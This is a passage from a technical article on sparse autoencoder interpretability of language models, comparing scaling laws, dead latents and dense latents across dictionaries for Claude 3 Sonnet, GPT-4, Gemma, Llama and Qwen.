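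"Scaling Monosemanticity" uses training loss to compare dictionaries because those with low loss also tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, though it expresses little confidence that this is the best metric. It describes the scaling trends without giving the fitted equations, so other researchers can check whether an open model's curve has the same shape but cannot compare its slope with a published one.

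### OpenAI's formula

Gao and colleagues published their slopes. They measured only squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, and compared dictionaries with the same number k of active latents, which TopK makes easy.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" first followed Anthropic's approach and trained each dictionary only to the point that gave the lowest error for the compute spent. The error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest dictionaries. But the paper argues that this approach is hard to justify, because people train a language model for its predictions and a dictionary for its latents, and a wide dictionary can reach a low error more easily whether or not its latents are any better. With k = 32, it takes roughly 426 bits to specify which latents are active in a dictionary of 131,072, and roughly 650 bits in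 one of 16 million, so the wider dictionary uses more bits to describe each activation even before counting the latents' values.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports training dictionaries until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the dictionary's width. Each token also takes more compute to process in a wider dictionary, so doubling the width of a GPT-4 dictionary multiplies the total compute by 2^1.65, or about 3.1. This trend can't continue forever, because each doubling leaves about 22% fewer training tokens per latent, and a latent that hardly receives any training signal can't learn.

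For the GPT-4 dictionaries, the error after full training fits this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Rearranging makes it easier to read:

L(n, k) = 0.61 k^0.26 × n^(−a) + 0.27 k^(−0.085), where a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

The first part of the formula is a power law in width that becomes steeper as k rises. The second part is the irreducible loss, which doesn't depend on width. It is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary if the formula held that far. The table gives values calculated from the formula for two settings of k.

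| Active latents k | Exponent a | Irreducible error | Error at 131K latents | Error at 1M | Error at 16M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.277 | 0.231 |

The last column is an extrapolation, because OpenAI ran out of compute before it could train the dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence. It suggests that adding width would help little at that size, where two-thirds of the remaining error at k = 32 is irreducible. Even at a million latents, doubling the dictionary size removes 11% of the reducible error but less than 5% of the total, and takes about three times the compute. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, since otherwise reconstruction becomes trivial.

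Gao and colleagues also varied the language model, using a series of models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. With k fixed at 32, the larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width grew. A million latents should therefore reconstruct a small Gemma model better than they reconstruct a much larger commercial model, so in this respect the open dictionaries are not as far behind as their widths suggest.

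### Width in open models

OpenAI's report gives a scaling exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, which means each doubling of dictionary size cuts the error by 16%. Outsiders can check this fit directly because GPT-2 small is an open model.

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues compared dictionaries from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths doubling from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. They measured how much each dictionary increased the model's prediction loss, rather than fitting a scaling law to the squared error. At equal sparsity, wider dictionaries increased the loss less. The series excludes the dictionaries with a million latents because the team trained them with a different range of sparsity penalties.

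Llama Scope also found that, at the same L0, dictionaries with 128K latents explained more variance and raised the model's loss less than those with 32K at layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B. Two widths aren't enough to test a power law, however, since some power law passes through any two points. The Llama and Gemma results confirm the direction of the trend that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, but not its slope or the existence of a floor.

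Even if every open model had an exponent, the exponents would be hard to compare because they depend on how each group trained and measured its dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gives a steeper curve than ReLU on GPT-2 at the same sparsity. The groups also normalize the squared error differently. OpenAI and DeepMind divide it by the error from predicting the average activation, whereas the Llama Scope formula divides it by the squared length of the activation itself, which makes the same reconstruction look better if the average is far from zero.

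Text length also affects reconstruction error. OpenAI used passages of only 64 tokens, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, residual-stream activations are harder to reconstruct at later positions. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model represents more features there. For Llama, He and colleagues tested documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length they had trained on. The error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. GPT-4's errors on passages of ordinary length might therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones.

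Relative error also varies by layer in GPT-2 small, rising through most of the network and dropping again at the end. The scaling laws for GPT-4 and Sonnet could therefore differ just because one was fitted five-sixths of the way through the network and the other at the middle layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimated the width exponent at each layer of two models, one of them from the Gemma family. Depth alone could not reliably explain how the exponent varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted it better.

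### What a doubling of width buys

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a small study of text embeddings, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) report both their scaling-law fits and the measurements behind them. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, for use in tasks such as search. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. The dictionaries are public, but the embeddings come from a closed model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The study is therefore an independent check on the shape of the scaling law but provides little evidence about open models.

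For the astrophysics abstracts with 16 active latents, the fit was

L(n) = 0.61 × n^(−0.12)

Doubling the width multiplies the error by 2^(−0.12), or about 0.92, which is an 8% cut. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as many latents. The measured errors agree fairly well with this. Doubling the width from 3,072 latents to 6,144 cut the error by 6%, from 0.226 to 0.213, and doubling it again to 12,288 cut the error by another 8%, to 0.196.

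Extrapolating the formula much further gives absurd results. Multiplying 3,072 latents by 320 gives about a million, several times the number of abstracts in the collection. A dictionary that large could give every abstract its own latent and reconstruct the collection perfectly without revealing anything about astrophysics. O'Neill and colleagues fitted their law over only a fourfold range of widths and without an irreducible term, so it can't show whether reconstruction error has a floor.

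Their other fits had exponents from 0.13 to 0.18. The exponent mostly rose with the number of active latents, in line with the negative γ in OpenAI's formula, but for astrophysics it fell at 128 active latents. In the astrophysics series, the error also rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.105, as the width grew from 4,608 to 6,144, so small differences between the exponents probably mean little. Even at the highest exponent, 0.18, halving the error takes 47 times as many latents.

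### Error that width does not remove

Gao and colleagues' fits were much worse without an irreducible term, which they had not expected to need. In principle, a dictionary with enough latents can reconstruct anything, even with only one latent active at a time, because it can have a direction near every possible activation.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured part is close to random noise. The paper tests how noise would behave by training dictionaries on random vectors with 768 entries, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as a power of dictionary width with an exponent of only 0.04, so doubling the width cut the error by less than 3%. At that rate, halving the error would take 2^25, or about 34 million, times as many latents. Such a slow decline looks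 flat over any range of widths that is practical to train. On this account, the part of the error that seems irreducible would still shrink if the dictionary were large enough.

Losing noise would be harmless, but curvature, the other main explanation for the floor, is more worrying because it concerns structure that the model may well use. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each concept has one direction, but some concepts might form a continuous family. Suppose a model placed the times of day around a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, could reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with two of them active at most points. If the dictionary could use only one latent at a time, twelve evenly spaced directions would leave an average squared error of about 2.3%, and twenty-four would leave about 0.6%. Sparsity therefore favours covering the circle with many narrow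 latents, and there is no limit to how many training could assign to it.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calculates when families of features that lie on a manifold (a smooth curve or surface, possibly in many dimensions) use up the extra width. It ranks the families by how often they occur, and the i-th family's frequency is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A family's error falls as m^(−β) when it receives m latents. Training then divides N latents between the families to minimize the overall error.

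If α is smaller than β, the number of families with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. Extra width mostly goes to new families, and the overall error falls as N^(−α). If α is larger than β, the number of families grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because it remains worthwhile to add latents to the common families. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, doubling the width finds only about 54% more families. The overall error still follows a power law, falling as N^(−β). A smooth loss curve like those for Sonnet and GPT-4 is therefore not enough to tell whether a wider dictionary is finding new concepts or covering old ones more finely.

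Toy experiments in the same paper suggest that the bad case may have a limit. When the points in a family varied in strength as well as direction, both JumpReLU and ReLU dictionaries stopped benefiting from more latents after roughly two per dimension. For the circle, that would be four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. A real model's families could vary in strength like this, but the toy data can't establish that they do.

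Zaher and colleagues connect curvature to the error floor in actual dictionaries. They generated 150 artificial manifolds, varying the number of dimensions and the curvature independently. The number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell with width, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. Six Gemma layers had dictionaries at enough widths to estimate a floor, and the floors followed the order predicted from their geometry. Curvature leaves error because a few straight directions can match a curved surface closely near one point, but the mismatch grows with the square of the distance from it. Six layers is a small sample, and matching the order of the floors is weaker evidence than matching their sizes. Noise and curvature could both contribute to the remaining error, but the result makes it unsafe to dismiss that error as only noise.

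### Whether lower error means a better dictionary

Anthropic treated loss as a stand-in for quality, and OpenAI tested how well that works. Gao and colleagues measured their GPT-2 dictionaries in several other ways, and wider dictionaries generally did better on all of them:

- **Prediction.** With L0 fixed, the loss increase followed the squared error closely as width changed.
- **Known concepts.** For 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether text is base64, they looked for the single latent that best predicts the answer.
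- **Simple explanations.** An automatic method tried to describe when each latent fires, using short token patterns with wildcards, and they checked these patterns on new text.
- **Narrow effects.** They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's possible next tokens. It was equivalent to affecting 10–14% of them, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream.

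Raising k, the number of active latents, made the explanations worse but improved the results for known concepts and narrow effects, until k reached 512, close to the 768 entries of the activation vector. Lowering the error by raising k is therefore a different kind of improvement from lowering it by widening the dictionary.

A dictionary can score better on explanations when its word latents have absorbed a more general one, because a latent that fires only on a particular word is easy to describe with a token pattern. None of the four measures tests for absorption directly, although it became more common in Gemma Scope's wider dictionaries.

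O'Neill and colleagues also had one language model label each latent and another predict from the label whether the latent would fire on a new abstract. The predictions were more accurate for narrower dictionaries with fewer active latents, probably because broad topics are easier to label. The three dictionaries they concentrated on differed in both width and the number of active latents (k), so this result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

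Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a dictionary of unlimited width with one active latent could have no error, yet would be only a list of points without structure. Lower error is useful evidence when two dictionaries have similar widths and the same sparsity. Over a large range of widths, it has to be checked against the task the dictionary is for.

### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

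Anthropic's coverage law concerns whether a particular concept gets its own latent, rather than total error. Under this law, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire).

To find a concept's latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation about mid-twentieth-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just barely count, but one that only mentioned Feynman as an example would not.

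They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on each side. This works badly for some names, such as the element lead, so for the measurements behind the law they preferred concepts with a single, mostly unambiguous name. When they divided the frequencies by the threshold implied by the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries roughly coincided. Coverage rose in an S-shape from almost none to almost complete.

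The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were live. A concept should have about even odds of getting its own latent if its frequency is one in 12 million, or about 83 occurrences per billion tokens. A concept that appears 100 times per billion tokens should have slightly better than even odds, while one that appears once per billion is about 80 times too rare to reach this threshold. If all 34 million latents had been live, the threshold would have been about 30 per billion, and the dictionary would have covered considerably more concepts.

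Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which would be about 19 out of 32. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had extracted. That is plausible, but the count can't prove it, because the model might represent a borough by combining more general features, as it might New York City. Their search could also miss a borough's latent if it fired only weakly on the last token. Some of the names are also ambiguous. Camden, for instance, is also a city in New Jersey.

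Templeton and colleagues speculate that the law comes from Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the n-th most frequent item in a collection is about n times rarer than the most frequent. If concepts follow this pattern and a dictionary with N live latents covers roughly the N most frequent concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

Complete coverage would therefore take a great deal of compute. Once-in-a-billion concepts require about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary had. If a concept must also appear a fixed number of times in training for a dictionary to learn it, the training text would have to grow 83 times as well, and the compute by 83 squared, or almost 7,000 times. OpenAI's convergence trend for GPT-4 implies a smaller increase in text, 83^0.65 or about 18 times. But a concept 83 times rarer than one just common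 enough to get a latent now would then appear in training only about a fifth as often as the more common concept does now. Average error can be low long before the rarest concepts have latents, because rare concepts contribute little to the average.

An open dictionary also compares differently with Sonnet's depending on whether the scaling law is for reconstruction error or concept coverage. By the first law, a million latents reconstruct a small model more accurately than a large one, but by the second they cover concepts down to about the same rarity in any model, as long as the training texts are similar and most of the latents are live. A Gemma dictionary could therefore reconstruct its model well and still have no latent for something as obscure as a minor London borough.

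### Checking coverage in open dictionaries

The open collections provide most of what is needed to test the coverage law. If nearly all the latents are live, the frequency above which a concept usually has its own latent should fall from about 61 occurrences per million tokens at 16K latents to about 2 per million at 524K in the Gemma Scope series. Gemma Scope's training text is not public, so a researcher would have to estimate concept frequencies from other text. Llama Scope's dictionaries were trained on SlimPajama, which anyone can search. Under the law, their threshold is about 31 per million for the 32K dictionaries and 8 per million for the 128K ones, so a concept that occurs 15 times per million should usually have a latent in the wide dictionary but not in the narrow one.

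The firing rates in these collections can't replace such a test. In both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the typical latent fires less often as the dictionary gets wider, but this isn't evidence that the extra latents cover rarer concepts, because the average firing rate is L0 divided by width. With 50 latents active per token, it has to fall from one token in 655 at a width of 32K to one in 2,621 at 128K, whatever the latents represent. Llama Scope describes the shift as expected.

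The kinds of text that dictionaries handle badly suggest indirectly that frequency matters. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of The Pile, loss increased least on mathematics problems, which are very formulaic, and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect that this is because the dictionaries' training text was mostly English. The result is consistent with dictionaries covering rare material poorly, but it measures damage to predictions and doesn't show which concepts lack latents.

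Researchers could also use an open model to test whether a concept must be common in the model's training data or in the dictionary's for a dictionary to learn a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell, because Sonnet's dictionaries learned from text much like Sonnet's own pretraining data. With Llama or Gemma, researchers could train two dictionaries of the same width on the same model, adding many passages about London's boroughs to the text for one of them. If only that dictionary gained the missing borough latents, the model must already have represented the boroughs, and the latents would have been missing because of the dictionary's training text.

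## Dead latents

Some latents in a wide dictionary never fire, so the dictionary is narrower in practice than its stated width. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the Sonnet dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The number of live latents still grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million, but more slowly than the width. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number of dead latents. Later work mostly supports this, although groups count dead latents so differently that many published rates can't be compared directly.

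### How a latent dies

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. When a latent doesn't fire, the gradient for its parameters is zero. In the four-dimensional example earlier, latent 7 had a value of −3 before ReLU set it to zero. A small change to its encoder row might raise −3 to −2.99, but the output would still be zero and the loss would stay the same. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because the decoder multiplies that direction by zero. If this happens on every token, the latent's own parameters stop changing.

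Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how latents die and how some revive. In a TopK dictionary, a latent with positive values can be dead because it never ranks among the k largest. It often revives during training, as the latents that outrank it shrink. A latent whose value is negative on every input is harder to revive. In the dictionaries they studied, the encoder first subtracts a bias vector shared by all latents, and such a latent revives only if training moves that vector far enough. The Sonnet encoder had no shared bias, so a latent that was negative on every input had essentially no way to revive.

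Many latents can be dead before training starts. If the average activation is a long vector μ, a latent whose random starting direction points away from μ gets a large negative contribution on every token. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For values that are negative on every input, they derive

share dead at the start = Φ(−C/γ)

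Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a check over 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5, and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% as γ increases. Competition in TopK dictionaries can make the share of dead latents much higher.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that started out negative on every input. This helps explain why the same training setup left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. But Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents for every language model they tried.

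The sparsity penalty can also kill latents during training. In a Transformer Circuits Thread update, Anthropic attributed a cluster of ultra-rare latents to the L1 penalty, which it said was killing latents before they learned a useful direction. This fits the suggestion that the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's one-layer experiment were slowly dying.

### Ways to keep latents alive

In Anthropic's one-layer report, Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically resets the weights of dead latents to point towards inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. A later method, ghost gradients, gives dead latents an artificial training signal.

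Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published a month before the Sonnet paper, describes a recipe that uses neither. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead over 10 million samples. The published examples are dictionaries of 131,072 latents on transformers with one or four layers.

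Templeton and colleagues used this recipe for Sonnet. Anthropic had already warned that the initialization might cause problems in wide dictionaries, because the initial reconstruction error grew with width. As a rough estimate, if F latents have random directions of length r in D dimensions, about half of them fire on a given activation x, and together they reconstruct about F r²/(2D) times x. At Anthropic's suggested length of 0.1, and with D = 4,096 as in Llama-3.1-8B, the first reconstruction would be about 1.3 times x at 1 million latents and 41 times x at 34 million. Training would then have to shrink the latents drastically, which could push many below zero permanently.

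Llama Scope avoided this overshoot by setting r to √(2D/F), which makes the multiple 1 at any width. It is unknown whether the overshoot killed latents in Sonnet's dictionaries. Gao and colleagues also matched the length of the first reconstruction to the input, but found no benefit in a GPT-2 dictionary of 128K latents that already used the transpose.

OpenAI initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss. They counted latents as dead if they hadn't fired for 10 million tokens. At each training step, the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, e = x − x̂. The squared error of this reconstruction is added to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32, so the dead latents learn to represent what the live ones miss. This takes only about 10% more compute.

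In Gao and colleagues' tests on a GPT-2 dictionary with 2 million latents, up to 90% of the latents died without remedies. With the auxiliary loss, almost none were dead by the end of training. In the GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, 7% were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. That left more than 15 million live latents, compared with 12 million in a Sonnet dictionary twice as wide. TopK itself doesn't explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries also had few dead latents when the researchers used resampling or gradually increased the penalty.

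However, the auxiliary loss applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a latent with a negative value on every input still receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues compared remedies on a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model where γ is about 8. About 75% of latents were dead with standard training and 25% with the auxiliary loss. Subtracting the average activation before training kept the rate near zero. A dictionary trained this way with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for a standard dictionary with 8,192 latents.

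Llama Scope used no revival loss because dead latents were "rarely an issue". He and colleagues had found that some latents didn't fire until halfway through training when k was fixed throughout. So they started with k at 4,096, the length of Llama's activation vector, and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of training. This gives every latent a better chance to learn a useful direction before competition becomes severe.

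Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) complicate the claim that dead latents were rarely an issue. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, they counted dead latents in Llama Scope over 10 million tokens and found them concentrated in the dictionaries for attention outputs and for the last two layers' MLP outputs, with far fewer in the residual stream. Attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, so a latent that starts in a random direction points partly into dimensions where there is little to detect. In a dictionary of 1 million latents trained on Llama's attention outputs, 87% were dead. Starting the latents within the dimensions in use and switching to an optimizer designed for sparse gradients reduced this to below 1%.

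### Dead latents and rare ones

A latent that does not fire in a sample may still fire on other text. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, the chance that it does not fire in T independent tokens is about e^(−pT). For a latent that fires once per million tokens, this chance is about 90% over 100,000 tokens but only 0.005% over 10 million. The chance is somewhat higher in real text, because mentions of a concept cluster in the same documents.

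The number of tokens sampled therefore matters greatly when comparing dead latents in Llama Scope and Sonnet. In training Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed for about 10% of latents to be inactive over 100,000 tokens, and accepted that a larger dictionary might have more. They expected the inactive latents to include ultra-rare ones as well as failed ones. If a tenth of a dictionary's latents fired once per million tokens and the rest fired often, about 9% of all latents would look inactive over 100,000 tokens and almost none over 10 million. Sonnet's widest dictionary would appear to have even more dead latents if they were counted over 100,000 tokens. Fewer than 300 of its 34 million latents are active on an average token, so the average latent fires at most once in about 112,000 tokens. A latent firing at that rate would have a 41% chance of being silent over 100,000 tokens.

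Some authors instead count a latent as dead if it fires below a minimum rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives 0.01% of the time as an example, but says the threshold should depend on the setting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) typically uses the same cut-off. Sonnet's widest dictionary has fewer than 300 latents active per token, so at most 3 million of its latents can fire as often as once in 10,000 tokens. At this cut-off, at least 91% of the dictionary would be dead, including most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as live.

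Even 10 million tokens may be too few to tell dead latents from rare ones in a dictionary of 34 million. Suppose the r-th most common latent fires on one token in r, which roughly matches the coverage law. The probability that it never fires in 10 million tokens is then e^(−10,000,000/r). If 16 million latents fired at these rates, about 12 million would fire at least once in the sample, which is what Templeton and colleagues observed, and about 4 million would not. On this assumption, about 4 million of the 22 million latents counted as dead were only rare. The same calculation explains only about 1% of the dead latents in the 4-million dictionary, because nearly all of its latents would fire at least once in the sample.

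These figures are very uncertain. The assumed firing rates add up to only about 17 active latents per token. If Sonnet's true average was close to 300, its latents probably fired more often than assumed and the sample missed fewer of them. The sample missed more if firing rates drop more steeply than assumed among the rarest latents. Still, rarity probably can't explain most of the 65%, and it explains almost none of the 35%.

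A rare latent isn't necessarily a good one, either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data, reports that many latents counted as dead over 1 million samples still fired occasionally, even with an auxiliary loss. It suggests that training had settled into a poor solution. Some of Sonnet's rare latents could likewise be failures of training rather than detectors of obscure concepts.

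### Model, width or recipe

The rates below all use a count over roughly 10 million tokens, so they are the easiest to compare.

| Source | Activations | Width | Recipe | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Small transformers | 131K | Transpose, penalty warm-up | Under 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Sonnet, residual stream | 1M | Same | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Sonnet, residual stream | 4M | Same | 35% |
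| Templeton and colleagues | Sonnet, residual stream | 34M | Same | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 2M | No remedies | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream | 16M | Transpose, auxiliary loss | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 1M | Before their changes | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 1M | Adapted start and optimizer | Under 1% |

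The Sonnet rows show that width mattered under Anthropic's recipe, since the model and layer stayed the same. Sonnet's activations were probably not the main problem, because a long average activation would also kill latents in a narrow dictionary, and only 2% were dead at 1 million. The GPT-4 row shows that a very wide dictionary can avoid a high death rate. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and Anthropic chose the number of training steps for its widest dictionary to minimize loss rather than dead latents.

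Narrow dictionaries can also have high death rates. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, trained on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. A constraint on training reduced the share to near zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 77.4% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of about 16,000 on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, in an experiment using 50 million tokens. Tripling the width raised the rate to 89.4% and added only about 1,500 live latents. At the original width, scoring latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation, reduced the rate to 28.2% and added about 8,000 live latents. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of the base version of Qwen3-8B with about 64,000 latents each, and reports a "negligible" number of dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries.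 The Qwen team used OpenAI's auxiliary loss and removed activations of extreme length. The two papers don't share a definition of a dead latent, but such a large gap on closely related activations suggests that the difference comes from how the dictionaries were trained.

The Gemma results are less precise. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 comment that the team's dictionaries for Gemma 7B had little feature death except at layer 27. This suggests that the layer can matter even with the same recipe. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind plots firing frequencies over about 51 million tokens but doesn't state a death rate. The Gemma Scope 2 recipe includes the transpose and a gradual increase in the sparsity penalty.

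The high share of dead latents in Sonnet's dictionaries therefore probably reflects a training recipe that stopped working well at large widths. Dictionaries trained on open models have the same problem, but it can often be avoided, at least at widths up to about 2 million latents. Which remedy works still depends on the activations, as the results for attention outputs and protein models show. Anthropic has since changed its method. According to Simon and colleagues, the January 2025 version, announced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, sets each latent's initial encoder bias so that the latent fires at a target rate. For comparisons with open dictionaries, Sonnet's widest dictionary is best treated as having about 12 million latents, or perhaps 16 million if the rough estimate of rare latents is right.

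## Dense latents

Most latents fire on a tiny share of tokens, but a few fire on a large share. Researchers commonly call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents contribute disproportionately to L0, the average number of latents active per token, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has an L0 of 50 and contains 50 dense latents that fire on 30% of tokens on average. Those 50 are 0.3% of the dictionary but account for 15 of the 50 latents active on an average token. Dense latents are also hard to label from the texts that activate them, so for years many researchers treated them as noise.

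### The first reports

In June 2024, Anthropic compared standard dictionaries, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, with TopK and Gated dictionaries. A Gated dictionary uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its value. TopK and Gated dictionaries gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity but also had more latents that fired often. The table gives the number of latents with firing rates above each of two thresholds, both well below one token in ten.

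| Dictionary | L0 | Latents firing on more than 1% of tokens | Latents firing on more than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that both newer dictionary types have more dense latents than the standard one. This holds for the Gated dictionary only at the lower threshold, since it had fewer latents above 1% than the standard dictionary.

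A TopK run with k = 100 had dozens of latents that fire on more than one token in ten, and most seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic gave no exact counts for such latents. The densest latents in a run with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents were less worrying, so Anthropic recommended training sparser dictionaries. Anthropic said only that the language model for that run had 18 layers.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 appeared the same month, and Lieberum and colleagues cite it among the earlier reports on very frequent latents. GPT-2 small is open, so the evidence for dense latents never came only from closed models. Dense latents also depend on the type of dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were the standard type, which had few very frequent latents in Anthropic's comparison.

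In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues measured how often latents fired over 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They used a series of sparse autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each twice as wide as the last, with an L0 of around 50. Most latents fired less often in wider dictionaries, as expected, but a cluster of extremely frequent latents remained at every width. If these latents were just broad concepts that a small dictionary had no room to divide, feature splitting should have broken them up.

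For Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed to keep the share of latents firing on more than a tenth of tokens below 2%. This limit is very loose, because an L0 of 50 is enough to guarantee it for a dictionary of 32K or 128K latents. If 500 latents each fired on a tenth of tokens, they would account for the entire L0, so fewer than 500 can fire more often than that. That is 1.5% of the 32K dictionary and 0.4% of the 128K one.

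### Training artefact or real signal

One explanation for dense latents is the training objective. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an L0 penalty controls only the average firing frequency. Ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%. TopK has the same limitation, since it fixes only the total number of active latents. A latent can therefore fire constantly as long as it lowers the reconstruction error, even if it mixes fragments of many unrelated concepts.

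The other explanation is that some of the information in a language model really is dense. For example, a model needs information about its position in the sentence at almost every token, so a latent that tracks this should fire often. Both explanations predict that dense latents persist as dictionaries get wider, so the Gemma Scope histograms can't be used to distinguish between them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on activations from layer 25, the last layer, of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. For each dictionary, they removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents (every direction that a combination of them can produce) from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they trained another dictionary after removing the subspace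 spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

At both widths, the new dictionary, trained with the dense subspace removed, had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. If the training objective produced dense latents from any activations, the new dictionary should have learned a new set. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps.

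This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in Gemma's activations, but weaker evidence that each one represents a real dense feature. A subspace where many sparse concepts overlap could also produce dense latents, and removing that subspace would eliminate them. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The control also matched only the number of latents removed, so the dense latents may have accounted for much more of the variance than the control latents did.

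### Pairs of opposite latents

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. This happens because a latent's value can't be negative, so one latent can represent only half of a line. If a signal is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the dictionary needs one latent for each side. When the signal is present on every token and is positive about half the time, each latent in the pair fires on up to half of all tokens.

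To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent i with every other latent j and took the largest product of two cosine similarities:

sᵢ = max over j of [sim(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × sim(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)]

If both similarities are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues looked for such duplicates and found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those firing on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, so it isn't specific to one model or training method.

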